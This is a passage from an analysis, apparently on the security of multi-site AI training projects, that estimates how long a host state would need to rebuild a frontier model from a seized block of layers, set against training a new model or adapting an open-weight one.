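The largest runs now use far more compute than the reference model. In *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, Bhatia (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's total at nearly 10²⁷ operations, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

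Some leading models took much less compute to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that training most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have taken more.

Clusters have also grown. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If a joint project had that much computing power split equally among four sites, each would have the equivalent of 175,000 H100s. The table shows how many days a rebuild would take with 175,000 H100s and with 20,000, all running at 40% of peak speed. It uses a ratio of 0.42 for the first site and 1 for the last.

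| Original training compute | First site, 175,000 | Last site, 175,000 | First site, 20,000 | Last site, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ (reference model) | 3 | 6 | 22 | 53 |
| 10²⁶ (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 7 | 17 | 61 | 146 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 35 | 84 | 305 | 731 |
| 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) | 70 | 167 | 609 | 1,462 |

A host state with 175,000 processors could rebuild any of these models within six months, even if its block of layers was useless. The project's main protection is then the state's lack of processors, but a project that builds a large site in a partner country supplies that country with processors as well as layers.

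Most countries have few other large clusters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Outside those two countries, the seized site might well be the state's largest cluster. The state could also combine many smaller clusters, but Kryś and colleagues point out that spreading training across sites does not reduce the total compute it needs.

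If the state uses only the machines at its own site, the rebuild time is proportional to the length of the original training run, whatever the model's size. At a ratio of 0.42, a model trained for 100 days on four equal sites takes 167 days to rebuild, and one trained for 200 days takes 334. Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to the longer runs.

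All these figures assume that the state succeeds at the first attempt, but developers use a great deal of compute on preparation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. About half of its compute went to research and training in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Nobody has published a recipe for rebuilding the missing layers, so a state should expect to need a lot of compute for trials.

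### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the rule for training compute is the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the total number of parameters would give a result 18 times too high.

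The share h should also count active parameters. If every layer has the same design, a quarter of the layers still contains a quarter of the active parameters, and the compute figures per token stay at 83% and 92%. The state's machines must still hold every expert in memory, however, including those that a given token does not use.

It is less clear how to apply the laws for reused weights. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, which is far beyond the range in which Mallik and colleagues found reused weights most helpful. If all parameters are counted, the ratio is only 22, which is close to the edge of that range. The researchers tested only dense models, so their results don't show which count to use.

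Reinforcement learning also takes compute. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt tasks and reward good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On a general index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. A state that matched only the original's pretraining loss could therefore end up with a model about as capable as GPT-4o, even if the original was as capable as o3.

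Suppose reinforcement learning made up a share r of the original training compute, and that the held block saves nothing at this stage. If R is the ratio for pretraining alone, the ratio for the whole job is

R_total = r + (1 − r) × R.

With R at 0.42, the rebuild takes a total of 0.53 of the original compute if reinforcement learning took a fifth of that compute, and 0.71 if it took half. On a quarter of the original cluster, a rebuild that matches a 100-day run would take 213 or 283 days. If the state seized the block after reinforcement learning, repeating that stage might take less compute, because the block's weights would include its effects. No experiment has measured that saving.

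### Other uses for the same compute

A state with enough compute to rebuild the reference model from its first site could instead spend 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations training a new model of the same size on 6.25 trillion tokens. The original was trained on 15 trillion. By Liew and Kato's formula for training from scratch, the new model's loss would be about 0.05 higher than the original's, and its perplexity about 5% higher. That difference is all the state gains from the seized layers in the favourable case, and it gains nothing from them at a last site whose block is worth no more than random weights.

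The state could also continue training an open-weight model. The same compute would train Llama 3.1 405B on another 6.2 trillion tokens, or DeepSeek-V3 on another 68 trillion, more than four times the amount of text in its original training. With so much compute to spare, the state would probably do better to use a good part of it for reinforcement learning.

An open-weight model has all its layers, so the state would not have to enlarge or repair it. Liew and Kato found that extensive earlier training slows later learning much less when a model keeps its size. For training on code, their fitted exponent falls from 0.113 when starting from scratch to 0.096 after a first stage of 15 trillion tokens. For stacking, it falls from 0.092 to 0.028. They also cite a model that was trained on 2 trillion tokens, converted into a mixture of experts and trained on another 0.4 trillion. A new mixture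 of experts would have needed 2.4 trillion tokens to match it, so the earlier training counted in full.

The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only three to ten months. A first-site rebuild takes 167 days, or five and a half months, and a last-site rebuild takes 400 days, or thirteen months. If the seized model was level with the frontier, a free open-weight model might match it before the shorter rebuild finished and very probably would before the longer one did. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, frontier training compute would double during the shorter rebuild and increase almost sixfold during the longer one.

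Rebuilding makes most sense for a state that holds the first site or several neighbouring sites of a model well ahead of anything public. It makes no sense for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, because the state can download something better. For models between these extremes, a 167-day rebuild is worth starting only if the state expects no open-weight model to match the original within that time.
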